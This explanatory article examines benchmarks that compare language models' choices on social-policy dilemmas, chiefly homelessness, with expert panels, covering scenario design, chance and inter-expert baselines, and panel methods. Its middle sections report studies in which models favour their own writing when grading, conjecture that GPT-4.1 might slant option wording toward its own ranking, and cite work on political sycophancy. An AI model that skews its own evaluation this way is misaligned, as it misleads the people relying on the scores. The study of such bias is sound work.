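# Benchmarks that compare AI models with experts on social policy: design, limits and the inter-expert baseline

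## What a policy-judgement benchmark measures

A policy-judgement benchmark compares a language model's choices on questions of public policy with the choices of people who work on those questions for a living. A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. This ability lets it answer questions, summarise documents and recommend a course of action. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can compare models on the same terms.

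A benchmark score is useful only if the tasks represent the ability people care about, a property researchers call construct validity. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that trusting scores without it can be dangerous where decisions affect citizens' rights and welfare. The problem is acute in policy because being good at policy can mean knowing the rules, knowing what the public wants, or judging a hard case as an experienced practitioner would, and each has its own kind of benchmark.

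### Rules, opinions and dilemmas

Some policy questions have right answers. For example, a person in Missouri who has lost eligibility for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, may ask how long the money left on their card will last. Missouri removes it 274 days after issuing it, even if the person has used the card since. The evaluation company Vals AI collected 459 such questions for its *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), and experts on the programme validated a checklist for each, with 2,931 points in total. A second language model plays the client, and a third marks the tested model's advice against the checklist. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.93%.

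Scores depend heavily on the test conditions. In the original study in June, models averaged 28.2% when they had to reply immediately, without a web search, and 58.4% when they could search and ask the client questions. Most of that gain came from the questions. Marking still requires judgement, even with an answer key. When Vals AI checked the marking model against its experts on 124 points, the model and the experts agreed on 80.6% of them.

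Other answer-key benchmarks test how well models read policy documents. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, assembled claims about research reports. They had models sort the claims into six categories of truthfulness, which allowed for claims that were partly wrong. The models were 48 to 54% accurate, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The RAND team still concluded that the models might need modification and further testing before anyone relied on them for high-stakes work.

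*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers Chinese and US federal policy broadly, with 21,000 questions at three levels: recalling a date or a term, understanding why a policy exists and whom it serves, and applying it to a case. The eleven models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored higher on application than on recall. On the Chinese questions, they scored 42 to 62% for recall and 69 to 80% for application, though the two ranges are not strictly comparable because the application questions included open answers that could earn part marks.

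Public-opinion benchmarks compare models' answers with survey responses, while the others use an answer key. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak (2023) used an early example, OpinionQA, to compare models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. They found a gap about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when they steered the model towards a particular group.

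In later work, models predict the public's answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model, on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The model answered each question twenty times while playing a member of a given group, and separately estimated what share of the group would pick each answer. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases, and the role-played answers were far more uniform than real people's.

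Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express such accuracy more practically, as the number of randomly chosen respondents needed to estimate the public's answers as well as the model does. The best of sixteen current models was equivalent to 23 respondents on established surveys and 49 on new polls, which came mainly from the United States and Western Europe. On surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, the best model was equivalent to only 13 to 17.

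Expert-judgement benchmarks give specialists and AI models the same policy dilemmas and compare their choices. A dilemma might ask whether a charity should spend its last grant on rent support or on shelter beds. No regulation covers that choice, and a survey would mostly record the views of people who have never run a shelter. Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind on homelessness in *What Would an LLM Do?*, and told their experts that there was no single correct answer.

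### One dilemma, two experts and a model

In an invented example, a town has money for one new service next winter. It can help families facing eviction pay their rent, open more beds in the night shelter, or hire a nurse to visit people who sleep outdoors. Each choice is an *option*, and the written account of the town and its problem, together with the fixed list of options, is a *scenario*. A shelter manager and a housing lawyer who know the town read the scenario and rank the options. They form the *panel*, the group of experts whose judgements serve as the reference. The model reads the same scenario and ranks the same options.

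| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter manager | Beds | Rent help | Nurse |
| Housing lawyer | Rent help | Beds | Nurse |
| Model | Rent help | Nurse | Beds |

A judge's *ranking* is the full order of the options, and the *top choice* is the option ranked first. The model shares its top choice with the lawyer but not with the manager, so it agrees with one expert out of two and scores one half. This score is compared with the *baseline*, which is the agreement between the experts. Here the baseline is zero because the lawyer and the manager have different top choices, so the model scores above it.

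Comparing the full rankings gives the opposite result. The three options form three pairs, and two judges agree on a pair if they put the same option ahead. The manager and the lawyer agree on two of the three pairs, because both rank the nurse last. The model agrees with the lawyer on two pairs and with the manager on one, an average of 1.5, so it falls below the inter-expert baseline that it beat in the previous comparison. A single scenario proves nothing about a model, and real benchmarks average over many, but averaging does not guarantee that the two methods will give the same result.

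### Aligned, correct, representative, safe

Le Coz and colleagues say they aim to find out whether models are aligned with domain experts. "Aligned" here means only that a model tends to choose as the experts on the panel do, though the word can easily suggest more.

Agreement with experts does not make an answer correct. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of models that vote on policy proposals, used topics on which experts have long agreed, such as vaccination and free trade, and still cautioned that such consensus "does not guarantee correctness". Matching an expert is even weaker evidence of correctness where experts disagree, because a model that matches one of them perfectly must differ from another. The same problem arises in finance. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), professionals' financial models of a company often scored poorly when graded against another professional's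 model of the same company.

Agreement with experts is also different from agreement with the public. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with both standards in decisions about who should get scarce housing help. On ten pairs of households, models behaved much as lay people had in an earlier experiment. But when two models ranked hundreds of real households by vulnerability, their rankings were almost unrelated to those from the scoring systems that homelessness services use. The correlations ran from about -0.20 to 0.22, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

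Two limitations weaken this contrast. For confidentiality reasons, the researchers could use only two small models on the real households, while the comparison with lay people included larger ones such as GPT-4. The scoring systems are also a poor proxy for expert judgement, since they barely predicted which families and young people caseworkers placed. Still, the study shows why a good result against one human standard cannot substitute for a result against the other.

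A model's agreement with experts does not show whether it would give the same advice tomorrow, which also matters for whether it is safe to use. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model can be unreliable when it compares cases two at a time. It can contradict itself within one run, by placing household A above B, B above C and C above A, or it can produce a consistent ranking in each run that differs from one run to the next. They tested three models on homelessness services and emergency-room triage. Llama contradicted itself least, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs, so a buyer who checked only for contradictions would have picked a different model from one who checked only for stability.

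Consistency does not show good judgement either, because a model can give the same unsuitable advice every time. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had models divide social budgets for Spain and Germany and found that their preferences were stable but did not follow the country's circumstances.

### Who wants the evidence, and what they can find

Governments are the most obvious audience for these benchmarks, because their staff already use AI models. A survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), found that 27% say AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The most common use was background research on policies. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds that public servants often adopt generative AI without formal oversight, and presents structured trials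 as a way to manage the risks before full deployment. The European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) describes civil servants using it to draft emails, summarise reports and flag compliance issues.

Deciding whether to use a model calls for a panel of experts when its output could shift a priority, but not when it only drafts an email. Non-profits face such decisions when they divide emergency housing funds or choose between medical outreach and job training, and non-profits in four cities requested the homelessness work by Le Coz and colleagues. Caseworkers decide about a particular household and a particular place.

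Caseworkers may also want help with the tasks that models do worst. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was keeping some families in its system for too long. Language tools could help track whether case notes showed progress towards a family's goals, but they missed developments that took social-work training to recognise, and practitioners would have wanted support with those.

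Officials will find few suitable benchmarks. Rystrøm and colleagues drew six requirements for such benchmarks from the literature on public administration. The tasks should depend on one another, as steps in an office procedure do. They should also be realistic and reflect work that public bodies do, or work under the same constraints. The results should report performance, what the system costs to run, and whether it treats different groups fairly.

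One review gathered more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Of the 640 papers in the final count, 518 dealt with agents as the review defined them. Successive filters for realism, linked tasks and public-sector relevance cut these to 308, then 94, then 8. None of the eight reported all the required measures.

A language model did most of the sorting, and the researchers labelled 54 papers by hand. Agreement between the two was poor on whether tasks were linked, and the model counted fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the researchers did, so the figure of eight could be wrong. The zero is more reliable, because only one of all 518 agent papers, on any subject, reported both cost and fairness.

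Including expert-judgement benchmarks would not have raised the count, because a set of separate dilemmas cannot meet the requirement for linked tasks. Such a set also covers little of the job, since, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, public servants spend only a small part of their time on discretionary decisions compared with administration and coordination. Those decisions include some of the ones with the most at stake for the people concerned, so it is reasonable to test them separately, provided nobody treats the result as a measure of the whole job.

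Even within that slice, interpreting the match rate requires knowing the rate expected by chance and how often experts match one another. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared models with members of the Chilean public on choices between two policy proposals. The models matched people's choices between 53 and 61% of the time, when random guessing would match 50%. With four options, random guessing would match only 25% of the time, so a 50% match rate would be well above chance. How good that is would also depend on whether experts match one another 40% or 80% of the time. A charity director who reads only that a model picked the same option as a local expert in half the scenarios can't yet tell whether that is good.

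## Writing the scenarios and the policy options

The way a writer describes the options in a scenario affects how often judges agree, whether by chance or through shared expertise. If one of four options is clearly bad, every judge avoids it and agreement rises. Agreement can fall when two options are nearly the same, because judges who want the same policy may choose different ones.

### From one scenario to 170

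Le Coz and colleagues posted their paper on homelessness in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026. After consulting experts, they wrote one scenario by hand, about the housing shortage in Barcelona. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, used it as a pattern, and the researchers could compare the model's output with it. GPT-4.1 then wrote 40 scenarios each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana. It also wrote 10 "universal" scenarios with no particular setting, which let the researchers see how much local context changes people's choices. Each of these 170 scenarios has four options.

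Every scenario has the same four fields.

| Field | Contents | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A title that sums up the dilemma | – |
| Context | Local population, politics, budgets and history | 80 words |
| Policy options | Four proposals, with a paragraph on each | 35 words per option |
| Main capability restoration | The human capabilities that each option should restore | – |

In every scenario, a non-profit organisation faces the dilemma. This gives all the judges the same role, which matters because a mayor and a charity director could reasonably rank the same options differently. GPT-4.1 was prompted to think like a local expert and to use either a documented situation or a plausible invented one. The prompt excluded unlikely events, such as large-scale violence in a city with little crime.

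The last field comes from the Capability Approach, a theory of human development by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. It measures how well people live by what they are able to do and be, rather than by the resources they hold. For example, a shelter bed is the same resource for everyone but is worth less to a woman who would have to give up her dog to use it.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, or planning one's own life; affiliation, which covers living with others and being treated with dignity; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment, through politics, property and work.

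These tags let Le Coz and colleagues check whether a judge favours one kind of aim, such as physical safety, over others. The tags are rough, partly because an option can fit more than one. Nussbaum puts adequate shelter under bodily health and holding property under control over one's environment, so a permanent flat could carry either tag. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 assign the tags, so the results depend on how GPT-4.1 applied the theory as well as on how the researchers interpreted it.

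The team then removed repeated scenarios, regenerated incomplete ones and corrected factual errors. They also checked that the language was neutral and that no capability appeared too often. This last check may lead to options that no practitioner would pick, because they exist mainly to represent a neglected capability. For example, few homelessness charities have to choose between providing beds and providing opportunities for play.

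*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used the same model with tighter controls. It took its topics from existing political science classifications, covering five policy domains with six subdomains each. GPT-4.1 wrote 15 dilemmas per subdomain, 450 in all, and American crowd workers validated every one. Fixing the topics in advance prevents the model from deciding which parts of a subject are important. Crowd workers can tell whether an answer leans left or right, but they would struggle to judge whether a plan suits Johannesburg. Local experts are needed for that check, preferably ones who will not rank the scenarios later.

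### Spending €24 million in Barcelona

Le Coz and colleagues print one scenario in full, the first in the Barcelona set. The city has received €24 million from the European Union's pandemic recovery fund for "urgent housing innovation". Planners want to spend part of it on APROP, a programme that turns shipping containers into small flats. People sleeping rough near Plaça de les Glòries could move into 92 of these flats within eighteen months.

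Critics would rather fund rent vouchers in neighbouring towns, where rents are lower, or Housing First, which gives homeless people a permanent home straight away and offers them support. Neighbourhood groups fear that another block of containers will speed up gentrification and destroy community gardens. City elections are a year away, and the non-profit Habitat Digne BCN must recommend one plan before the city freezes the money.

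| Option | What the money pays for | Scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container homes | 30-square-metre units on city land, with social workers on site, for rough sleepers with chronic illnesses first | 92 homes | Support for up to five years |
| Permanent flats | Existing flats in nearby towns (two-thirds of the grant) and rent guarantees for private landlords (the rest) | No figure | Permanent |
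| Rent vouchers | Vouchers tied to 40% of median rent, with job coaching | 600 vouchers | Time-limited, with a two-year target for leaving poverty |
| Community land trust | The disputed plots at Glòries, for a resident-led trust with co-operative flats, urban farms, studios and art therapy | 50 homes | Permanent |

The options are usefully similar in some ways, since all four address the same problem in about 60 words and each has a plausible supporter. They are much harder to compare on scale. Dividing the grant by the number of homes gives about €261,000 for each container unit and €480,000 for each land-trust flat, including land, staff and gardens. An expert who does this calculation may reject the land trust at once, while one who doesn't may like it for the gardens. The same calculation is impossible for the permanent flats, because their description doesn't say how many there would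 be, and for the vouchers, because theirs gives no cost.

Three of the four options also bundle several measures. Someone who believes in vouchers but thinks job coaching is useless has to rank the pair as one item, and nobody can tell from the ranking which half decided it. The land trust combines housing with farming and art therapy, so someone could rank it low because they dislike co-operatives or because they oppose spending housing money on pollinator gardens.

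Some of these plans could also run at the same time. The container homes and the land trust appear to compete for the same site, but the vouchers and the permanent flats compete only for money, and the second plan already splits its budget. Two experts might both want to spend half the money on flats and half on vouchers. Since each must put one option first, their rankings can differ even when they agree.

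The wording also favours some options. The voucher description ends with a warning that the plan assumes private landlords can absorb the demand without raising rents. None of the other three descriptions mentions a weakness, and the one for permanent flats criticises "temporary structures". *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) is worded more carefully. For each of 50 contested policy questions, such as whether to replace means-tested welfare with a universal basic income, it gives two opposing one-sentence positions of similar length and in the same tone. One sentence is too short to include a budget or a neighbourhood dispute, but the same care would work on longer options if either all of them mentioned a drawback or none did.

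### How the options change the score

The 25% match rate for random choices among four options assumes that every option is a serious one. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If two judges both rule out one dominated option and choose at random among the other three, they match 33% of the time. If they both rule out two, they match 50% of the time.

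An option that everyone ranks last also inflates agreement on full rankings. Four options form six pairs, and two judges who rank them at random will agree on three pairs on average. If both judges put the same option last and order the others at random, they will agree on the three pairs that contain it and, on average, on half of the other three. That is 4.5 pairs out of six, or 75%. Because dominated options raise both expert-expert and model-expert agreement, a benchmark with many of them will make almost any competent model look like an expert.

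Near-duplicate options lower agreement between experts. If a scenario offers vouchers for 18 months and vouchers for 24 months, two experts who both want vouchers and care little about the length will put the same version first only half the time. With four options, their full rankings are affected less, because the order of only one of the six pairs is in doubt. Careless duplication therefore lowers agreement more in a benchmark that reports only top choices.

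One possible fix for both problems is to keep only the scenarios that divide people. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) does something similar for ethical dilemmas. To avoid rewording one template, it combines four features: the moral tension, the relationship between the people, the setting and a complicating factor. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a dilemma for each combination. Three other models then estimate how likely they are to choose each option, and a dilemma is kept only if their estimates differ enough.

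The grid is worth copying, but the filter is risky when the benchmark compares a model with experts. Dropping every scenario on which the panel agrees would lower the measured agreement between experts, making a mediocre model look good by comparison. It is safer to test the scenarios on experts outside the panel, replace options that none of them would consider, and keep the scenarios on which they agree. Practitioners do agree about some cases that look hard, and a model should get credit for agreeing with them.

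Missing facts cause a different kind of disagreement. In the Barcelona scenario, an expert may know or assume that the recovery fund restricts what the city can buy. The container homes would stand on city land, while the land trust would have to buy the disputed plots, and a reader cannot tell who would sell them. Judges fill such gaps from their own experience, and a model fills them from its training data. Their rankings then differ because they are based on different assumptions about the city.

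The universal scenarios give the least local information, so they leave readers to fill in the most details. They are also the only scenarios that experts from different cities both ranked, so the comparison between experts depends on them.

Writers can reduce guesswork by giving every option the same budget, stating how many people each would help and for how long, and explaining why the charity cannot split the money. These details make a scenario less like real work, where figures are often missing. Writers may leave gaps on purpose to test judgement under uncertainty, but some of the recorded disagreement will then come from different guesses about the facts.

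Even well-written scenarios can repeat one another. Forty dilemmas about Barcelona are all set in the same housing market, and many could depend on the same choice between shelter now and permanent homes later. An expert with a firm view on that choice will answer all of those dilemmas the same way, so ten scenarios may reveal only two or three beliefs.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) measured a stronger form of this dependence by testing models on 40 policy cases from 11 countries, using five styles of prompt. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation that lies between cases rather than within them, was 0.671. A further answer on the same case therefore adds much less information than an answer on a new one. Answers to different scenarios about the same trade-off should be less correlated than this, but they will still be correlated. Labelling each scenario with its main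 trade-off lets researchers count how many separate questions they have asked.

### When the model ranks its own options

GPT-4.1 wrote the policy options, and it is also the model whose choices Le Coz and colleagues compare most closely with the experts'. This may give GPT-4.1 an unfair advantage, although ranking options is arguably a different task from writing them.

Evidence on one well-measured form of bias supports this defence. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, then take one another's tests. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, so that an easy test would not look like favouritism. Compared with human-written tests, this ratio was on average 0.103 higher on models' own mathematics tests and 0.058 higher on their own language tests, where 0.1 is a tenth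 of the reference models' average score.

Yuan and colleagues then tested each step of benchmark creation separately. When a model supplied only the answer key for human-written questions, its advantage was almost as large as before, at 0.092 and 0.055. A model that marks a wrong answer as right tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test. Its advantage was only 0.021 and 0.006 when it reworded human questions in its own style, and 0.025 and 0.008 when it chose the questions. In the homelessness benchmark, experts supply the reference rankings, so GPT-4.1 cannot benefit from errors in its own answer key, the largest source of bias in these experiments.

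Writing the scenarios in English also helps limit the advantage a model has on texts it wrote itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested GPT-4.1 and two other models on translation. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, all three translated them, and a separate scoring program ranked the translations. When the models wrote in languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, GPT-4.1 ranked about a quarter of a place higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. This advantage disappeared when they wrote in English, probably because models produce varied prose in English but repeat a few patterns in languages with less training text, and each model handles its own patterns best.

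Using English does not fully prevent models from favouring their own answers. In a separate chat task where the models also judged the answers, GPT-4.1 favoured its own by about a fifth of a place in both English and Bemba.

Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on policy questions for PolicyBench, the Chinese and American benchmark in their *PolicyLLM* paper. Three models, which they call examiners, wrote the questions: GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen-3. Seven models answered questions from one examiner, from two, and from all three. The scores of four of those models, in per cent, are enough to show the pattern.

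| Model answering | All examiners | GPT-4o only | Claude only | Qwen-3 only | Own questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 82 | 71 | 85 | 83 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84 | 49 | 69 | 89 | 71 |
| Qwen-3 | 89 | 88 | 86 | 92 | 88 |
| Llama 4 | 82 | 88 | 84 | 89 | – |

GPT-4o gains 7 points on the questions it wrote, and Claude loses 15 on its own. Bao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o benefits from familiarity with its own style and that Claude is too strict with itself. The table does not support these conclusions well. Llama 4 wrote none of the questions but still gains 6 points on GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o does better on Qwen-3's questions than on its own. If GPT-4o had an advantage on its own questions, leaving them out should lower its score, but the score rises from 75 to 83. Claude does badly on its own questions, but it also scores below its usual level when they are left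 out.

Differences in difficulty between the question sets seem to outweigh any effect of authorship. Some caution is also needed because two of the averages printed beside the results do not match the scores they summarise. The choice of examiner does affect how the models rank, as the order of the seven models on GPT-4o's questions had a correlation of only 0.34 with their order on the mixed set.

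Newer work on questions with checkable answers finds no general advantage for the model that wrote them. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out which versions of a program satisfy a rule, using questions written by several models. No model tested did significantly better on questions from its own developer's models than on those from other developers' models. Gemini did worse, scoring 70.0% on questions from its own developer's models and 83.9% on the others.

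The defence that ranking differs from writing is weaker for policies, because a policy ranking has no checkable answer. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that models favour their own work most clearly when they score or compare free text, as they do when ranking four paragraphs. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), the GPT-4 and Cohere models both gave higher scores to the policy recommendations they had written themselves.

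But GPT-4.1 wrote all four options in each scenario, so a general bias towards its own prose cannot favour one option over another. Any favouritism would have to come from the content. GPT-4.1 might describe an option it would rank high more positively, or add a warning to one it would rank low. The Barcelona voucher option carries such a warning, though it is unclear who or what added it. When GPT-4.1 later ranks the options, the slant it wrote into the text would reinforce its original ranking. The experts read the same text and may be swayed in the same direction, which would raise agreement without any shared judgement about homelessness.

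That route is a conjecture, but researchers could test it. Local experts and a second model would each write scenarios on the same topics as GPT-4.1's, and the panel and several models would rank them all. If GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts rises more on its own scenarios than other models' agreement does, authorship is helping it. The comparison with other models is needed because one writer's items may be easier for everyone, as PolicyBench shows. The test would need far more than a single handwritten scenario.

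Until someone runs the test, the defence is only partial. It addresses the concern that GPT-4.1 might recognise its own answers, but not the model's choice of topics or the way it presents each option.

Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to show whether model-written scenarios are as difficult as human-written ones. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for library cataloguing tasks, reports that Gill and colleagues used models to rewrite two reading-comprehension tests. The new questions met the guidelines for human question-writers but were easier for models than the originals.

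If an expert writes one option in a scenario and a model writes the other three, the tested model and the expert panel may choose differently because of the prose. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that models choosing between two products tended to pick the one with a model-written description. In a small companion experiment, people chose the human-written description over GPT-4's by 138 to 59. Each scenario should therefore have one writer, or one editor who rewrites all four options, and the benchmark as a whole should have several writers.

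### Real cases and local languages

Scenarios can also come from choices that people have faced. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses 5,728 posts from Reddit advice forums, each with a description of the problem, two options, and the benefits and drawbacks of both. The dilemmas concern jobs and friendships rather than policy, but the format would suit a policy benchmark, because listing benefits and drawbacks for every option prevents one-sided warnings like the one in the Barcelona scenario. Pokharel and colleagues used records of real households that needed housing help, which are closer to policy practice.

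Real cases are scarcer than invented ones. *PolicyBench* draws on 721 Chinese and 603 American policy documents, and Bao and colleagues had doctoral researchers in public policy, law and social science lead the writing of its harder questions. Only 256 of the benchmark's roughly 21,000 questions ask what someone should do in a particular situation. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* has only 40 cases because each needed established evidence of the policy's effects. A dilemma with no correct answer does not need that evidence, so a benchmark of expert judgement can draw on more real cases, including proposals that a council debated but never adopted. The writer should hide what the council eventually did and change enough details that a model cannot recall the case.

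A model can still help with the drafting. According to *SHELF*, Majurski and Matuszek found that tests based on real documents could rank models in the same order as human-made tests. A council paper gives the model actual budgets and constraints, so it should have less to invent. It is also worth having experts help write the prompt. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, a prompt designed by subject experts consistently produced better recommendations than the alternative prompt.

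Language problems are harder to fix afterwards. Le Coz and colleagues tested models only in English, which they acknowledge is not the main language in all of their cities. Translation can erase a distinction that a choice depends on. Bao and colleagues report that models confused the Chinese regulatory terms *jiān dū* and *jiān guǎn*, and an English version might translate both as "supervision". An expert in Macau who read that version could not tell which power an option gave the government.

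Asking a model to write in the local language solves this only if the model writes that language well. Xu and colleagues found little bias overall when models wrote chat prompts in Korean, but much more in Bemba and Aymara. This suggests that model-drafted scenarios are a smaller risk in Spanish or Chinese than in isiZulu, which many people in Johannesburg speak at home. Local experts should write the scenarios in languages like isiZulu. If the model being tested has to read an English translation, some of the experts should also rank the options in that translation, to show whether it changes their choices.

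## Choosing the experts and collecting their rankings

Several kinds of people could reasonably rank the same four policies on homelessness, and each would bring different knowledge. A researcher knows which programmes have worked elsewhere, a shelter manager knows how they fail in practice, a city official knows what the budget rules allow, and someone who has slept rough knows which services people avoid. The choice of panel therefore largely determines what the benchmark measures.

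Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, collected public and expert judgements on how to limit the harm that AI does in the media. Members of the public suggested policies and rated them, while a panel with experience in policy, law, journalism and AI estimated the cost of each. The public gave government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news an average agreement rating of 5.8 out of 7. The panel excluded it as unworkable, since punishing false news would threaten press freedom. Neither group was mistaken, because the public was rating what it wanted while the panel was judging what a democracy could carry out.

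A benchmark that collects one overall ranking from each judge mixes these two questions, and a panel of officials will probably weigh them differently from a panel of people who have been homeless. The people affected would certainly set a different standard, and whether they should set it is a question about good policy.

The choice of judges matters even for everyday tasks. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared screened experts with crowd workers who had judged the same pairs of AI answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups reached different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Such differences are less likely to cancel out when a benchmark compares a model with one expert on ten scenarios.

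Researchers can save money by serving as their own experts, as Barnett and colleagues did, but their verdicts may differ from those of recruited experts. In a second dataset, Jha found that a benchmark's builders and the experts they had recruited disagreed on 30.5% of 246 comparisons, again counting only those where each group was unanimous.

### The homelessness panel

Le Coz and colleagues engaged a primary and a secondary expert in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend. The experts are scholars from several disciplines who work on homelessness in non-profits or closely with them.

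Each expert ranked 10 of the 40 scenarios about their own city, plus the 10 universal ones, from 1 (most preferred) to 4 (least preferred). The six experts produced 120 rankings, covering 40 of the benchmark's 170 scenarios. Nobody ranked the scenarios about Macau, so those scenarios can only be used to compare models with one another.

The researchers told the experts that there was no correct answer and asked them to use their ethical views as well as their knowledge of the subject and the place. These instructions discourage experts from guessing what the researchers hope to hear. They also invite disagreement about ethics, unlike a narrower question such as which plan would house the most people within two years.

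| Scenarios | Experts compared | Same first choice | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 2 | 50% | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 2 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Universal | 3 | 33% | 0.07 |

Kendall's tau compares full rankings. It is the share of option pairs that two judges put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score -1, and random rankings average 0. The two South Bend experts shared a first choice in two of ten scenarios, or 20%, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. One more match would have raised the figure to 30%.

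All six experts ranked the universal scenarios, but the published comparison includes only one expert from each city. It therefore uses three pairs of experts instead of the 15 possible with all six.

Domain experts also helped set the project's scope and review the generated scenarios. An expert who reviewed a scenario before ranking it may already have discussed it with the research team, which would make the ranking less independent than it looks.

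### Running the exercise

Experts should rank the scenarios alone before they discuss them. If they talk first, the most senior or persuasive person may sway the others, and the panel will seem to agree more than it does. Discussion can still be useful afterwards if the researchers keep both the original and revised rankings.

Researchers also have to decide whether all the experts rank the same scenarios. Suppose six experts have time for 20 scenarios each. If all six rank the same 20, every scenario gives 15 pairs of experts to compare, or 300 comparisons. If only two experts rank each scenario, the same effort covers 60 scenarios but gives just 60 comparisons. The first plan gives researchers more information about how experts differ, but it covers fewer policy problems. Its comparisons also overlap, because each ranking is used in five of them, so the 300 comparisons give less information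 than 300 independent ones would.

A sensible compromise is to have every expert rank a common core of scenarios and to divide the rest among pairs of experts, much as Le Coz and colleagues did with universal and local scenarios. The worst plan is to give each scenario to only one expert. Jha could not use PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with AI models, because no two people had rated the same conversation.

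Tiredness is a problem because 20 scenarios of the minimum length come to about 4,400 words. A tired expert may favour whichever option comes first, and if every expert sees the same order, this bias will look like agreement. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, avoided this when they asked dietitians and psychologists to choose between pairs of AI answers. They shuffled the order of the questions for each person, and also the order of the two answers. A policy benchmark should do the same with its four options and record the order each expert saw.

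A benchmark should also give each expert some of the scenarios again a few weeks later, to measure how consistent their answers are. For example, two experts with identical views might each pick their true favourite of four options 80% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. They would both pick the favourite in 64% of scenarios and the same other option in about 1%, so they would agree with each other about 65% of the time. Each would also match their own earlier answers at the same rate.

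The two experts disagreed on a third of the scenarios, but the repeat shows that they don't hold different views on that many, since each agrees with the other at least as often as with themselves. If self-agreement were 90% and agreement between the experts 50%, most of their disagreement would reflect a lasting difference between them. Repeats are needed to tell these cases apart.

If the interval is only a few days, experts may remember what they wrote, but if it is a year, they may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as a new housing law.

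### One choice, a full ranking or every acceptable option

The earlier example of the shelter manager and the housing lawyer can show how much the form of the question matters. Suppose the town could also pay for job training, and both experts would happily fund either beds or rent help, but neither of the other options. The manager slightly prefers beds, and the lawyer slightly prefers rent help.

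| Question | Manager | Lawyer | Apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one | Beds | Rent help | None |
| Rank all four | Beds, rent help, nurse, training | Rent help, beds, nurse, training | Five of six pairs |
| Rate each from 1 to 5 | Beds 5, rent help 4, nurse 2, training 1 | Rent help 4, beds 3, nurse 2, training 1 | Close, but the lawyer marks lower |
| Mark every acceptable option | Beds, rent help | Beds, rent help | Complete |

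The experts' opinions are the same in every row, yet a benchmark that asked for one choice would record them as opposed.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater considers more than one answer reasonable but has to give only one. They studied AI models that grade the output of other AI systems. Developers usually choose such a model by checking how well its grades match people's. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 models, developers who made raters give a single answer could pick a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one they would have picked by asking for every reasonable answer.

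The error is greatest when experts and models break ties differently. If both consider beds and rent help acceptable, but the experts usually pick beds and the model usually picks rent help, the model will look wrong in almost every such scenario. Adding scenarios will not correct this, because the error always runs in the same direction.

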